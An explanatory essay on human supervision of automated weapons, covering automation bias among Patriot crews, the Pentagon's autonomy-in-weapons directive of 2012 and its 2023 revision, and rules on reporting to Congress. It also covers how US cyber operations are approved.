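These laboratory tasks are weak evidence about vigilance, because participants knew that a decision was coming every few seconds. The best evidence on long watches comes from the US Army's inquiry into its Patriot crews. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley joined the team that tried to answer this question.

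The team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train and operate. The team found two main causes of the 2003 accidents, as Hawley recounts in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Engineers had automated every function they could and left the operators to monitor the rest, without considering whether people could do that job. Crews had trusted the computer uncritically, as their training and commanders encouraged them to.

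Hawley argues that supervising an automated weapon is harder than operating a weapon by hand. Operators have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. They lose track of the wider situation, so they are slower to notice something abnormal and need longer to take over. Over months, they also lose the skills they would need after taking over. The Army required "positive human control" of automated weapons but never clearly defined it, and Hawley complains that having "a warm body" at the controls was often enough to satisfy the rule.

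This is an expert diagnosis made after an accident. The team had no comparison group and did not count how many errors crews caught or missed. But the team studied real crews using the real weapon, and Hawley had warned about the same problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

Laboratory studies may understate how likely supervisors are to miss a machine's errors, because the machines in those studies were wrong about half the time. An air defence computer that often misidentified aircraft would never enter service. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a weapon's computer could therefore reduce its errors while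 making the supervisor less likely to catch those that remain.

### Consent or veto

Psychologists call a veto "management by exception", meaning that the computer carries out its plan unless the operator objects. This corresponds to a human on the loop. Under "management by consent", the computer waits for the operator's approval, which corresponds to a human in the loop.

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell studied operators who each managed four simulated drones. *Mitigation of human supervisory control wait times through automation strategies*, the thesis behind that work, describes how operators had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit while unexpected events forced them to change the plan. The amount of scheduling help varied by group, from none to management by exception, which left operators with only a veto.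 The management-by-exception group performed best on several measures but also showed signs of automation bias.

Operators may have worked faster because they spent less time questioning the computer. But a veto doesn't always produce better results. In a 2002 experiment on supervising several simulated vehicles during a search for targets, Ruff and colleagues found that consent clearly outperformed both a veto and manual control. Which works better probably depends on the task and its tempo. Neither experiment used crews in combat or established how often a supervisor would stop a wrong shot.

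The Army moved Patriot partway towards requiring operators' consent to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered launchers kept in stand-by, but an order to bring them to ready soon led to the destruction of an American F/A-18. Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly approve each engagement. According to Armed Forces Journal, it had the same effect as stand-by without the drawbacks. Bringing the launchers to ready would no longer be enough to start an engagement, though the operator must still decide whether the computer is right.

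### People make these mistakes without machines

People also misidentify targets when no computer is involved. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They wounded two fellow Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

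In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts a mistake made when every source pointed the same way and he trusted the people reporting to him. This looks a lot like automation bias, except that the advisers were human. He accepts that AI might have prevented the mistake by combining sensor data and flagging contradictions. He still wants a person to decide in close combat, because a soldier has to infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open sea, where the surroundings are less confusing.

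His own case supports only the first half of this argument. The platoon was wrong about who was where, which better sensors can often determine. It did not misread anyone's intentions. His examples of reading intent are plausible, but they don't test whether exhausted soldiers do it well.

The experiments also suggest that the problem is partly about advice in general, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In the cadet study, people changed their answers at nearly the same rate for an AI (6.5%) as for a human analyst (6.1%). Among the civilians, the rates were 12.1% for the AI and 11.1% for the human.

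Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case of a crew wrongly rejecting a machine's correct output. That is broadly fair, but the crew misread or misreported the Aegis data rather than considering a clear warning and overruling it.

A proper comparison would show the same targets to a person alone, a machine alone, and a machine with a supervisor, but none of these experiments did. In the cadet study and Holbrook's, the advice was right or wrong at random. The experiments measure how far people defer, not whether supervision makes a good weapon safer. That depends on how many wrong shots the supervisor catches and how often the supervisor stops a correct one.

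Suppose a supervisor stops 60% of mistaken engagements and 5% of correct ones. In a war with many friendly flights and few missiles, the computer might propose 13 engagements, of which four are mistakes. On average, the supervisor would then save 2.4 aircraft and let through 0.45 missiles. During a mass attack with 980 real missiles and 20 mistakes, the same supervisor would save 12 aircraft and let through 49 missiles. Whether that is worth it depends on what the missiles are aimed at and whether another defence can stop them. The supervisor is equally skilled in both cases, so a force can't use tests of the supervisor alone to decide how much supervision it wants.

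### What might help

Training has the most support, though much of the evidence is indirect. The cadets' results fit the idea that education helps, but they can't isolate its effect. Hawley's team tested training more directly by giving soldiers from an operational Patriot unit expert instructors and repeated, deliberate practice. The team judged the results positive, but Hawley's account gives no scores and mentions no comparison group. The Army later let units obtain the extra equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

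Inexperience is another obstacle. According to Armed Forces Journal, operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army often reassigns them sooner. Simulators are of limited help because the situations that most need human intervention are the hardest to rehearse. After a Patriot test, the Pentagon's head of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, said the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

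*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards for users but does not find any one design safe in every respect. Cummings and Mitchell report that operators tended to treat all probabilities alike when a display did not show uncertainty visually. If a screen labels a track only as "missile", the operator cannot see whether the identification is nearly certain or doubtful. Showing the uncertainty would help the operator decide which tracks to check more closely, provided that the computer estimates it accurately.

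Reducing the number of alarms should also help, since people may switch off an alarm that sounds too easily, as happened on the USS Stark. But none of the experiments described here varied the number of alarms, so they don't show how much difference this would make. A higher alarm threshold would also miss more real threats, and operators who rarely hear a false alarm may stop checking whether alarms are correct.

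Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. In an earlier study, Buçinca and colleagues reduced overtrust with similar measures, but the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook's participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. So besides deliberating, people probably need something to check the recommendation against, such as a second sensor or a list of friendly flights.

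A forced pause also uses time that a crew may not have. A crew with ten seconds to decide about a supersonic missile would lose half of them to a five-second delay. The same delay makes almost no difference when officers are choosing the weapon's mode and firing rules, before any missile is in the air.

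## The Pentagon's directive of 2012 and its revision of 2023

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the Department of Defense's first directive on autonomy in weapons on 21 November 2012. It assigned responsibility for developing and using these weapons and set guidelines to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive defined these as uses of force that harmed people or objects the operators had not meant to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allowed.

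Patriot's destruction of a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003 fits that definition. The directive does not mention Patriot, but its list of possible causes of failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications, all of which played a part in Iraq. The list also includes jamming and decoys, so a gun that works as its engineers intended but fires at a decoy has failed by the Pentagon's definition.

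The first version was due to expire in November 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it. In May 2017, the Department of Defense updated some titles and references and dropped the expiry date, but changed nothing of substance. The 2023 revision took effect on 25 January. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023), which carries the official announcement, attributes the revision to new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment, and describes the core of the policy as unchanged.

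Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. He told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon wanted to clear up confusion about points the 2012 directive had not made explicit. Most of the edits do clarify the directive, but a few let the military field more defensive weapons without senior review, and others relax the standards weapons must meet in testing.

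### Duties that apply to every weapon in scope

The 2023 revision kept the wording of the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, whether or not they need senior review. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, annotated the revised text clause by clause for a Washington think tank in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). He notes that the phrase has been central to the US position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant.

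As the Congressional Research Service interprets the standard, people can meet it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. The revision supports this interpretation because senior reviewers must now consider the judgement people can exercise in the weapon's "envisioned planning and employment processes".

The directive's requirements for a weapon's controls are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off by clear procedures. In 2023, the Pentagon added the example of a display that clearly indicates which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Confusion about this division of tasks contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

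Testers must check that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. They must look for unexpected behaviour and retest the weapon after changes. The revision adds monitoring after the weapon enters service, and testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram weapons that use AI. These duties now apply however the military buys the weapon. Scharre explains that some purchasing routes would not normally involve the Pentagon's central staff.

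The standard of proof became weaker, however. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that a weapon would function as anticipated, but since 2023 they have only had to provide "sufficient confidence". Scharre calls this a softer requirement, though it is arguably more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war. The revised text doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

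If a weapon picks a wrong target with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without an error, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. Hardly any programme could afford to fire 3,000 missiles, so testers would have to rely mostly on simulation, which may leave out the unusual situations in which the weapon would fail. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering now oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and Scharre expects this work to help settle how safe a weapon must be.

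The 2012 directive required a weapon to complete its engagements within a time that matched the intentions of its commander and operator. The 2023 revision also requires it to stay within a geographic area. A weapon that can't keep to these limits must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Scharre correctly concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography", but the text sets no maximum for either. A drone could search a city for a week and still comply if its commander intended that, so the clause does little to restrain a commander who wants a long search over a large area.

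### Senior review before development and before fielding

An autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption needs approval from three officials before formal development and from three before fielding. In 2012, the same three officials decided at both stages: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The Pentagon later split the acquisition post in two and gave the chairman's role in these reviews to the vice chairman.

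| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Policy; Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; Chairman | The same three |
| 2023 | Policy; Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman | Policy; Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman |

All three must approve, so any one of them can block a weapon. The review before development comes fairly late. Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins only after engineers complete a preliminary design review, so a team can research an autonomous weapon and experiment with early versions before asking for senior approval. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, which excludes tests and exercises but includes prototypes that units take on real operations.

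Before development, the reviewers examine the design and plans. Suppose the Army wants a drone that finds and destroys tanks by itself. The reviewers would have to verify that commanders could exercise appropriate judgement over its use, that it would stay within set limits of time and area, and that its design would make failures and tampering less likely. They would also look for a credible test plan and a preliminary legal review. In 2023, the Pentagon added a check that the design and planned use account for risks to things that are not targets. Scharre considers this important because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something their users did not intend them to.

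Before the military fields the same drone, the reviewers must verify that tests have assessed its performance in realistic conditions, that people have shown they can use it with appropriate judgement, and that lawyers have completed a full review. Since 2023, they have also had to verify that somebody will monitor the drone for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers have demonstrated that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Weapons that use AI must also follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which require, for example, that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

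The revised text requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Scharre considers this addition particularly important. If the tank-hunting drone got new software to attack supply trucks, it would probably need another review, since trucks are harder than tanks to tell apart from civilian vehicles. Small software updates would not need one, but the text leaves it to officials to decide which changes do.

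The revision also created a working group of officials from the Pentagon's policy, purchasing, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff. Horowitz explains in Breaking Defense that the group only prepares the papers for senior review and that senior officials decide, though the article itself describes the group as the form that review will take. The military services can also ask the group whether a particular weapon needs review. According to Scharre, the 2012 directive did not make clear whom to ask.

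### Waivers

In both versions, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review if there is an urgent military need, which Scharre calls an escape clause. The 2012 text allowed the two under secretaries *and* the chairman to request a waiver. The 2023 text uses "or", so in theory any one of the officials involved can now request one without the others' agreement.

The 2012 text also barred the Deputy Secretary from waiving the legal review. The 2023 revision dropped that restriction, but this probably weakens protection less than it seems to. In a separate clause that the waiver does not cover, the Department of Defense still requires the services to have lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. A waiver would remove the senior officials' duty to verify that this review had taken place.

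A waiver also leaves the testing duties and the standard of human judgement in place. But it removes the review in which senior officials would check that the service had met those duties, at a time when the service is in a hurry.

### The defensive exemption, clause by clause

Some supervised defensive weapons have been exempt from senior review since 2012. The revision widened this exemption considerably.

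| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A human operator can stop the weapon | An operator, defined as a person, can stop the weapon |
| Permitted targets | Anything except people | Materiel |
| What the weapon may defend | Manned installations and platforms | Installations and platforms with people, and uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operational deployment |
| Where the weapon may be | At the installation or on board the platform | Also elsewhere on a network |
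| Type of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same when people are present; no such condition for uncrewed vehicles and vessels |

Scharre explains that "materiel" is the military's term for equipment as opposed to people, and considers the targeting rule unchanged in substance. In both versions, a weapon may be exempt if it selects a missile or an aircraft, but not if it selects a soldier. An exempt weapon's target may still have people inside, as the Tornado and the F/A-18 did.

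The extension to networked defence is a larger change. According to Scharre, the original directive in effect required people to be in the same place as the weapon, so that they could, for example, shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now a supervised missile launcher on one island could defend a base on another and still be exempt. A launcher far from the base can intercept a missile earlier, but a remote supervisor can't stop it if the data link fails. The Patriot accidents show how much poor communications can hamper a crew.

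The extension to uncrewed vehicles goes further. Scharre gives the example of Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle, which would have required senior approval under the 2012 rule. Under the 2023 revision, it doesn't, as long as an operator supervises it and it fires only at materiel.

The Pentagon also left two conditions out of the clause on uncrewed vehicles. To be exempt, a weapon that defends people must provide "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but one that defends an uncrewed vehicle need only be defending it. Scharre notes the omission but does not explain it. The conditions may have seemed unnecessary, since an uncrewed vehicle under attack will usually have little time. But without them, the exemption is wider for protecting a machine than for protecting a crew. For example, if a boat with people aboard approached an uncrewed vessel so slowly that an officer had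 several minutes to decide whether to fire, a supervised weapon could engage the boat automatically and still be exempt.

Neither version of the directive defines "time-critical". The term clearly covers a supersonic missile that leaves a crew ten seconds to respond, but less clearly a single slow drone that the crew has watched for ten minutes. If it covers the drone too, the exemption applies to most air defence. Otherwise, a weapon intended for both kinds of attack might need review because of its use against slow drones.

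Officials must also document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a checkbox to the purchasing process so that nobody forgets to ask whether the weapon qualifies. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. Without that approval, for example, a local commander can't take a gun that the Army bought to shoot down drones over a base and set it to fire automatically at intruders.

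### What became of the rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive also required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as armed drones, be unable to select and engage new targets by themselves if communications degraded or failed. They could still attack targets that an authorised person had already selected.

The 2023 text drops this rule but keeps part of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to function as an autonomous weapon. For example, a drone might normally attack targets that its operator picks, but be designed to pick its own if jamming cuts the link. That second mode makes it an autonomous weapon, so it would need senior review.

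But the 2023 rule concerns what designers intend, while the 2012 rule also required them to prevent a particular kind of failure. A software fault that made a drone start selecting targets after losing its link would violate the 2012 rule directly. Under the revised text, it would fall under the general duty to reduce failures to acceptable levels. That duty covers degraded communications, which the glossary lists as a cause of failure, but it gives engineers less precise instructions.

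Neither version has an equally specific rule for supervised defensive weapons, which matters more now that their supervisors may be far away. An operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, be *designed* to let a person intervene, so it might keep its exemption even while jamming prevents anyone from doing so. It would still have to stop or get further input if it could no longer act as its operator intended, but the operator might well intend it to keep firing during an attack.

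### Six weapons under the 2023 text

In the revised directive, the Pentagon added a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Weapons exempt from that review still need approval through the normal purchasing process. The flow chart gives the following results for six examples.

| Weapon | Covered by the directive? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Yes | Exempt |
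| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | Yes | Exempt |
| Loitering munition that picks its own tank | Yes | Needed |
| Supervised robot that defends itself against drones | Yes | Exempt |
| Sentry gun that selects people | Yes | Needed |
| Autonomous jammer aimed at equipment | Yes | Exempt |

A ship's gun is the standard example of the defensive exemption, because it protects a crew from fast missiles and an operator can stop it. The operator must be able to do so before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is hard with a gun like Phalanx. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute, so an operator who takes two seconds to react stops it only after about 150 rounds. That may be soon enough over empty sea, but not if another ship is behind the target.

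A weapon with an autonomous mode does not qualify for the exemption from review for semi-autonomous weapons, but Aegis and Patriot can still qualify for the exemption for defensive systems. Scharre's note on the semi-autonomous exemption could mislead readers about this, because he writes that a weapon with an autonomous mode must be reviewed and mentions Aegis and Patriot as systems with several modes.

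Homing missiles are exempt as semi-autonomous weapons because a person chooses their targets. The exemption is not limited to missiles aimed at materiel, so it also covers a missile that homes in on a person whom an operator has selected, even though it may be as deadly as an autonomous weapon.

The loitering munition needs both reviews because it searches for a tank that nobody has selected. Adding an operator with a stop button wouldn't exempt it, because although a tank is materiel, the munition isn't being used for defense. A version that could attack only tanks chosen by an operator would be semi-autonomous and exempt. If the military intends to use the weapon in both modes, however, it needs review even if crews rarely use the autonomous one.

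A robot that defends itself against drones would have needed review under the 2012 directive because it has nobody on board. The 2023 revision exempts it if it is on an operational deployment, a person can stop it, and it fires only at drones or other equipment. It would lose the exemption if its designers meant it to fight without a supervisor or to shoot at the soldiers who launched the drones.

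An autonomous sentry gun needs review because it selects people as targets, even if it has a human supervisor and is defending a base against a sudden attack. The Pentagon has not banned such guns, and three officials could approve one. A gun that only alerts a guard to an intruder and waits for the guard to select the target is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from review.

**The jammer** is exempt even without a supervisor because the force it applies is neither lethal nor kinetic (physical, like a bullet's). The 2012 text gave electronic attack as an example of such force. But jamming a crewed aircraft's navigation system may be dangerous, and the directive doesn't settle whether that would still count as non-lethal. A tool that disabled the same system through a computer network might not belong in the table at all, since the directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities.

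### Critics and the Pentagon's replies

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reviewed the revised directive with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. The two organisations credit the United States as the first country to publish such a detailed policy, and they welcome the new geographic limit. But they consider the directive inadequate because it permits every kind of autonomous weapon, including those that target people, if senior officials approve.

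Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements for all of them. The case for this approach is that whether a weapon is safe or lawful depends heavily on how a force uses it. Scharre similarly argues for judging weapons in the context of their intended use. A ban on automatic sentry guns, for example, would cover both a gun on a busy border and one in a sealed minefield where nobody but an attacker is likely to go. The case for a ban is that officials under pressure may approve weapons they should refuse. Some people also consider it wrong for a machine to select a human being as a target, however accurate it is, and no review process can answer that moral objection.

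Human Rights Watch also complains that neither version specifies what an "appropriate" level of human judgement is or who decides. The US government answers that the term has to be flexible. That is a reasonable defence of not having a single rule for every weapon, but it doesn't explain why there are no rules for particular types. For example, the Pentagon could set a minimum standard for supervising air defences, which it has operated for decades. It is partly clear who decides. The three officials do so for weapons that need senior review, while the decision on exempt weapons falls to the service and the ordinary purchasing process, and outsiders learn little about either.

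In its 2023 revision, the Pentagon removed several references to "control". An unnamed official told campaigners at a January 2023 briefing that this was for technical accuracy and to avoid confusion with "judgment". Human Rights Watch would have kept the word, because control includes the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the decision to do so. But its example is weak, because the deleted phrase was about losing control of a weapon "to unauthorized parties", such as hackers, and the revised text still addresses that risk in other words. The Pentagon also kept "control" in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which requires operators to retain control over the selection of targets.

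The criticism of the new definition of "unintended engagement" is stronger. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage" to unintended people or objects, while the 2023 version covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that this leaves out bystanders whom a weapon harms while hitting the right target. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the term. Each side is partly right. A burst that narrowly misses a friendly aircraft now counts as an unintended engagement even though it causes no damage, but harm to bystanders now counts only if it amounts to an unacceptable level of collateral damage.

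Human Rights Watch at one point describes the defensive exemption as covering "semi-autonomous" systems that select materiel targets, but the clause concerns operator-supervised *autonomous* weapons. This mistake makes the exemption sound more cautious than it is. The organisation accepts that an exemption of this kind may be legitimate.

Both versions let the United States sell or transfer these weapons through its existing export procedures. Human Rights Watch objects that the country loses exclusive control over a weapon once it is exported. A foreign army that buys an American weapon is not bound by the directive's rules on training and use, although an export agreement could impose similar conditions. The directive also applies only to the Pentagon, and not to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in US drone strikes, or to police and border agencies. The Pentagon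 cannot write policy for other agencies, so criticism of this limit applies more to presidents and Congress, who could have set a rule for the whole government.

The most practical complaint is about secrecy. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, more than six years after the policy took effect, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. When campaigners asked an official in January 2023 whether any weapon had undergone this review since, the official would not comment on individual systems.

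The 2019 statement is hard to interpret. The services may have avoided autonomous weapons that needed review, not wanted them, or found that everything they wanted was semi-autonomous or defensive. Officials may also have missed some weapons, since Scharre says that nothing in the purchasing process before 2023 required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed review. The statement suggests that in its first six years the review approved or refused few weapons, if any, so there was no practical experience to show whether it worked.

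### What the Pentagon must report to Congress

*Congressional Notification of Changes to Department of Defense Policy*, a provision of the defence act for fiscal year 2024, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. The Secretary must also explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The act for fiscal year 2025 added a requirement for annual reports. Under U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the Secretary must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that have received a waiver, those still under review and those that officials did not approve, with the dates of approvals and waivers. The first report was due by 31 December 2025 and had to cover all relevant earlier periods, so it should show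 whether any weapon has been through the process since 2012. The requirement ends on 31 December 2029.

A year later, U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a separate provision in the act for fiscal year 2026, gave the Secretary 30 days to report each waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. Under the 2025 act alone, the committees might have learned of a waiver almost a year after the Deputy Secretary granted it, when the weapon could already have been in combat. The new duty has no end date and also applies to any directive that replaces the current one. However, it would be of little use if the rewrite ordered in June 2026 abolished senior review, because weapons would no longer need waivers.

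The 2026 act also extended the annual reports to cover legal reviews and any waivers of them. Congress evidently did not want to rely on the separate clause that still requires lawyers to review each weapon.

Neither act requires the Pentagon to publish the reports and notices it sends to the committees. These must be unclassified, but they may have a classified annex, which could contain most of the useful detail. The committees can question officials about the documents, but campaigners and researchers can do so only if somebody releases them.

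The annual lists also leave out exempt weapons, because these never go through senior review and don't need a waiver. If officials decide that a missile system on an uncrewed ship falls within the defensive exemption, they must document that decision inside the Pentagon, but neither act requires them to tell Congress.

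## Why cyber tools were left out, and what governs them, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on autonomous weapons also leave out cyber tools, because the directive has never covered them. In 2012, the Department of Defense excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". It kept that wording in the 2017 update and shortened it in 2023 to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

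A cyber tool can select and engage a target much as a missile can. Stuxnet, a self-spreading program (a "worm") that researchers discovered in 2010, had to work inside an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, so nobody could steer it from outside. It checked each computer it reached for the industrial controllers that ran the plant's centrifuges, and did damage only where it found them. The United States and Israel probably built it, though neither has admitted this.

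If the Pentagon built a similar worm today, the directive would not require it to be designed to allow for appropriate human judgement, tested against an enemy who adapts, approved by senior officials, or confined to a set time and area. An autonomous jammer is exempt from senior approval but must meet the other requirements, even if it only blinds a radar for a few minutes.

It isn't always obvious whether the directive covers a tool. One system might bring down a drone by jamming its radio link, which is electronic attack and within the directive's scope. Another might exploit a flaw in the drone's software to make it land, which looks more like a cyber operation. Both systems bring down the drone, but the directive's testing rules may apply only to the jammer.

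### The reasons for leaving them out

The 2012 directive gives no reason for excluding cyber tools, but Scharre, who led its drafting, explained the decision in his 2018 book *Army of None*. He wrote that the drafters expected any policy on autonomy to be hard enough to get agreed, and that including cyber operations would have brought so many more offices into the negotiations that they might have ended up with no policy. The exclusion did not mean they thought autonomous cyber weapons were unimportant. Scharre's later notes on the revised directive do not discuss the clause.

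This is the most direct account available, and it is about office politics rather than how cyber weapons differ from other weapons. It also does not explain why the Pentagon kept the exclusion in 2023, when the policy was a decade old. Horowitz explained at the time that several other policies already governed cyber systems.

Reporters in 2012 put more weight on speed. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* reported that the Pentagon wanted to answer threats in real time but had too few specialists to do it by hand, and that the exclusion gave its programmers more freedom to automate. This explains why the Pentagon wanted automation, but not why it had to exempt automated cyber tools from a directive that lets a ship's gun fire without anyone's approval.

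A better version of the argument is that the tools themselves change quickly. A cyber tool often depends on a flaw in somebody else's software, and it may stop working as soon as the other side installs an update. If three senior officials had to approve the tool before development and three again before fielding, it could be useless by the time they finished. That is a good reason to exempt many cyber tools from senior review, but a much weaker reason to drop the duty to test them.

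Secrecy may have mattered too, since an adversary who learns of the flaw a cyber tool exploits can fix it. But the Pentagon also develops secret aircraft and missiles, and officials with the right clearances could review a cyber tool under a public rule without publishing anything about the tool.

A lack of lethal effect can't by itself explain why the DoD directive excludes cyber tools, because both versions apply expressly to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic" force. Cyber tools can also be lethal, because computers control dams, power grids and hospital equipment. *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), a news item in the journal Industrial Robot, describes electronic attack and cyber systems as "non-lethal" and outside the directive's jurisdiction. The 2012 directive did cover electronic attack, but partly exempted it from senior review.

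Horowitz's point about other policies is harder to dismiss, because presidents have made detailed rules for cyber operations. But the public rules mostly cover whether to carry out an operation and who decides. The directive also covers how engineers build and test a weapon. An official might approve a sensible operation without knowing that the tool tends to spread to the wrong machines.

### Who may approve a cyber operation

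President Obama approved a separate policy on cyber operations in October 2012, a month before the Pentagon issued its directive. The *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, usually called PPD-20, was secret until the Guardian published it in June 2013. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked it.

PPD-20 exempted "network defense", which meant protecting a network with its owner's consent and without unauthorised access to anyone else's. The people who ran a government network could therefore let software block hostile traffic without asking the President. In Dark Reading's *Obama Secret Order Authorizes Cybersecurity Strikebacks*, a senior official described network defence as "what you're doing inside your own networks" and said that cyber operations happen outside them, even if the purpose is defensive.

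Stricter rules applied to operations that disrupted, altered or destroyed something outside US government networks. Officials could use such an operation for defence only if network defence or law enforcement was not enough, or if a high-level review found that the operation had a clear advantage. They had to choose the least intrusive method feasible and make all reasonable efforts to identify the adversary, the target's owner and location, and the people the operation might affect. The government needed the consent of any country where it expected effects, unless it was acting in self-defence, or the President had made a specific exception or approved a military action that allowed it to proceed without consent.

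The President had to approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included loss of life, significant damage to property, serious economic or diplomatic harm to the United States, and significant retaliation against it. An operation that physically harmed nobody could therefore still need his approval if it was likely to provoke a serious response. Commanders did not need separate approval for cyber operations that were part of a military action he had already approved.

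PPD-20 also had an emergency procedure that let the Secretary of Defense act without the President's prior approval to prevent imminent loss of life or lasting national damage. The action had to be non-lethal, limited to what the threat required, and unlikely to have significant consequences. The procedure therefore could not cover the operations that most obviously needed the President's approval. It mattered more when approval was required for other reasons, such as for defensive operations with effects inside the United States.

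In August 2018, President Trump replaced PPD-20 with NSPM-13, a memorandum the White House has never published. *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a history by the privacy group EPIC, reports that the administration promoted the memorandum as a way for the Pentagon to launch offensive cyber operations without an elaborate approval process. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* describes it as letting the Pentagon and its Cyber Command start operations without first getting White House approval.

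Grant Schneider, the government's chief information security officer, said the new structure under NSPM-13 gave authority to the people who needed to make the decisions, and WorkScoop reported that a White House official credited it with "operational success". According to EPIC, critics feared reckless attacks, conflicts with foreign governments and damage to other agencies' work. Outsiders can't properly weigh these claims because they can't see the memorandum's text or most of the operations.

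The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 but did not abolish it. DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reports that NSPM-13 still governs which agencies can launch operations and that the second Trump administration plans to re-examine it. No replacement for the Pentagon's rules has become public, so it is unclear whether the President must still approve an operation that is likely to kill someone.

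The newest published rules apply to private companies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of 12 August, allows vetted American companies to break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, oversee the programme and must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve anything likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. A company that finds it has gone beyond its approval, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report at once.

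This puts a person in the loop for each operation, but not necessarily for each action within it. One approved package might involve thousands of machines, and the memorandum does not specify how far software may choose among them. The memorandum also encourages the government to automate parts of the programme where appropriate. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) compares the approval process to that of NSPM-13 and stresses that the memorandum does not allow companies to "hack back" on their own initiative. The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the detailed procedures.

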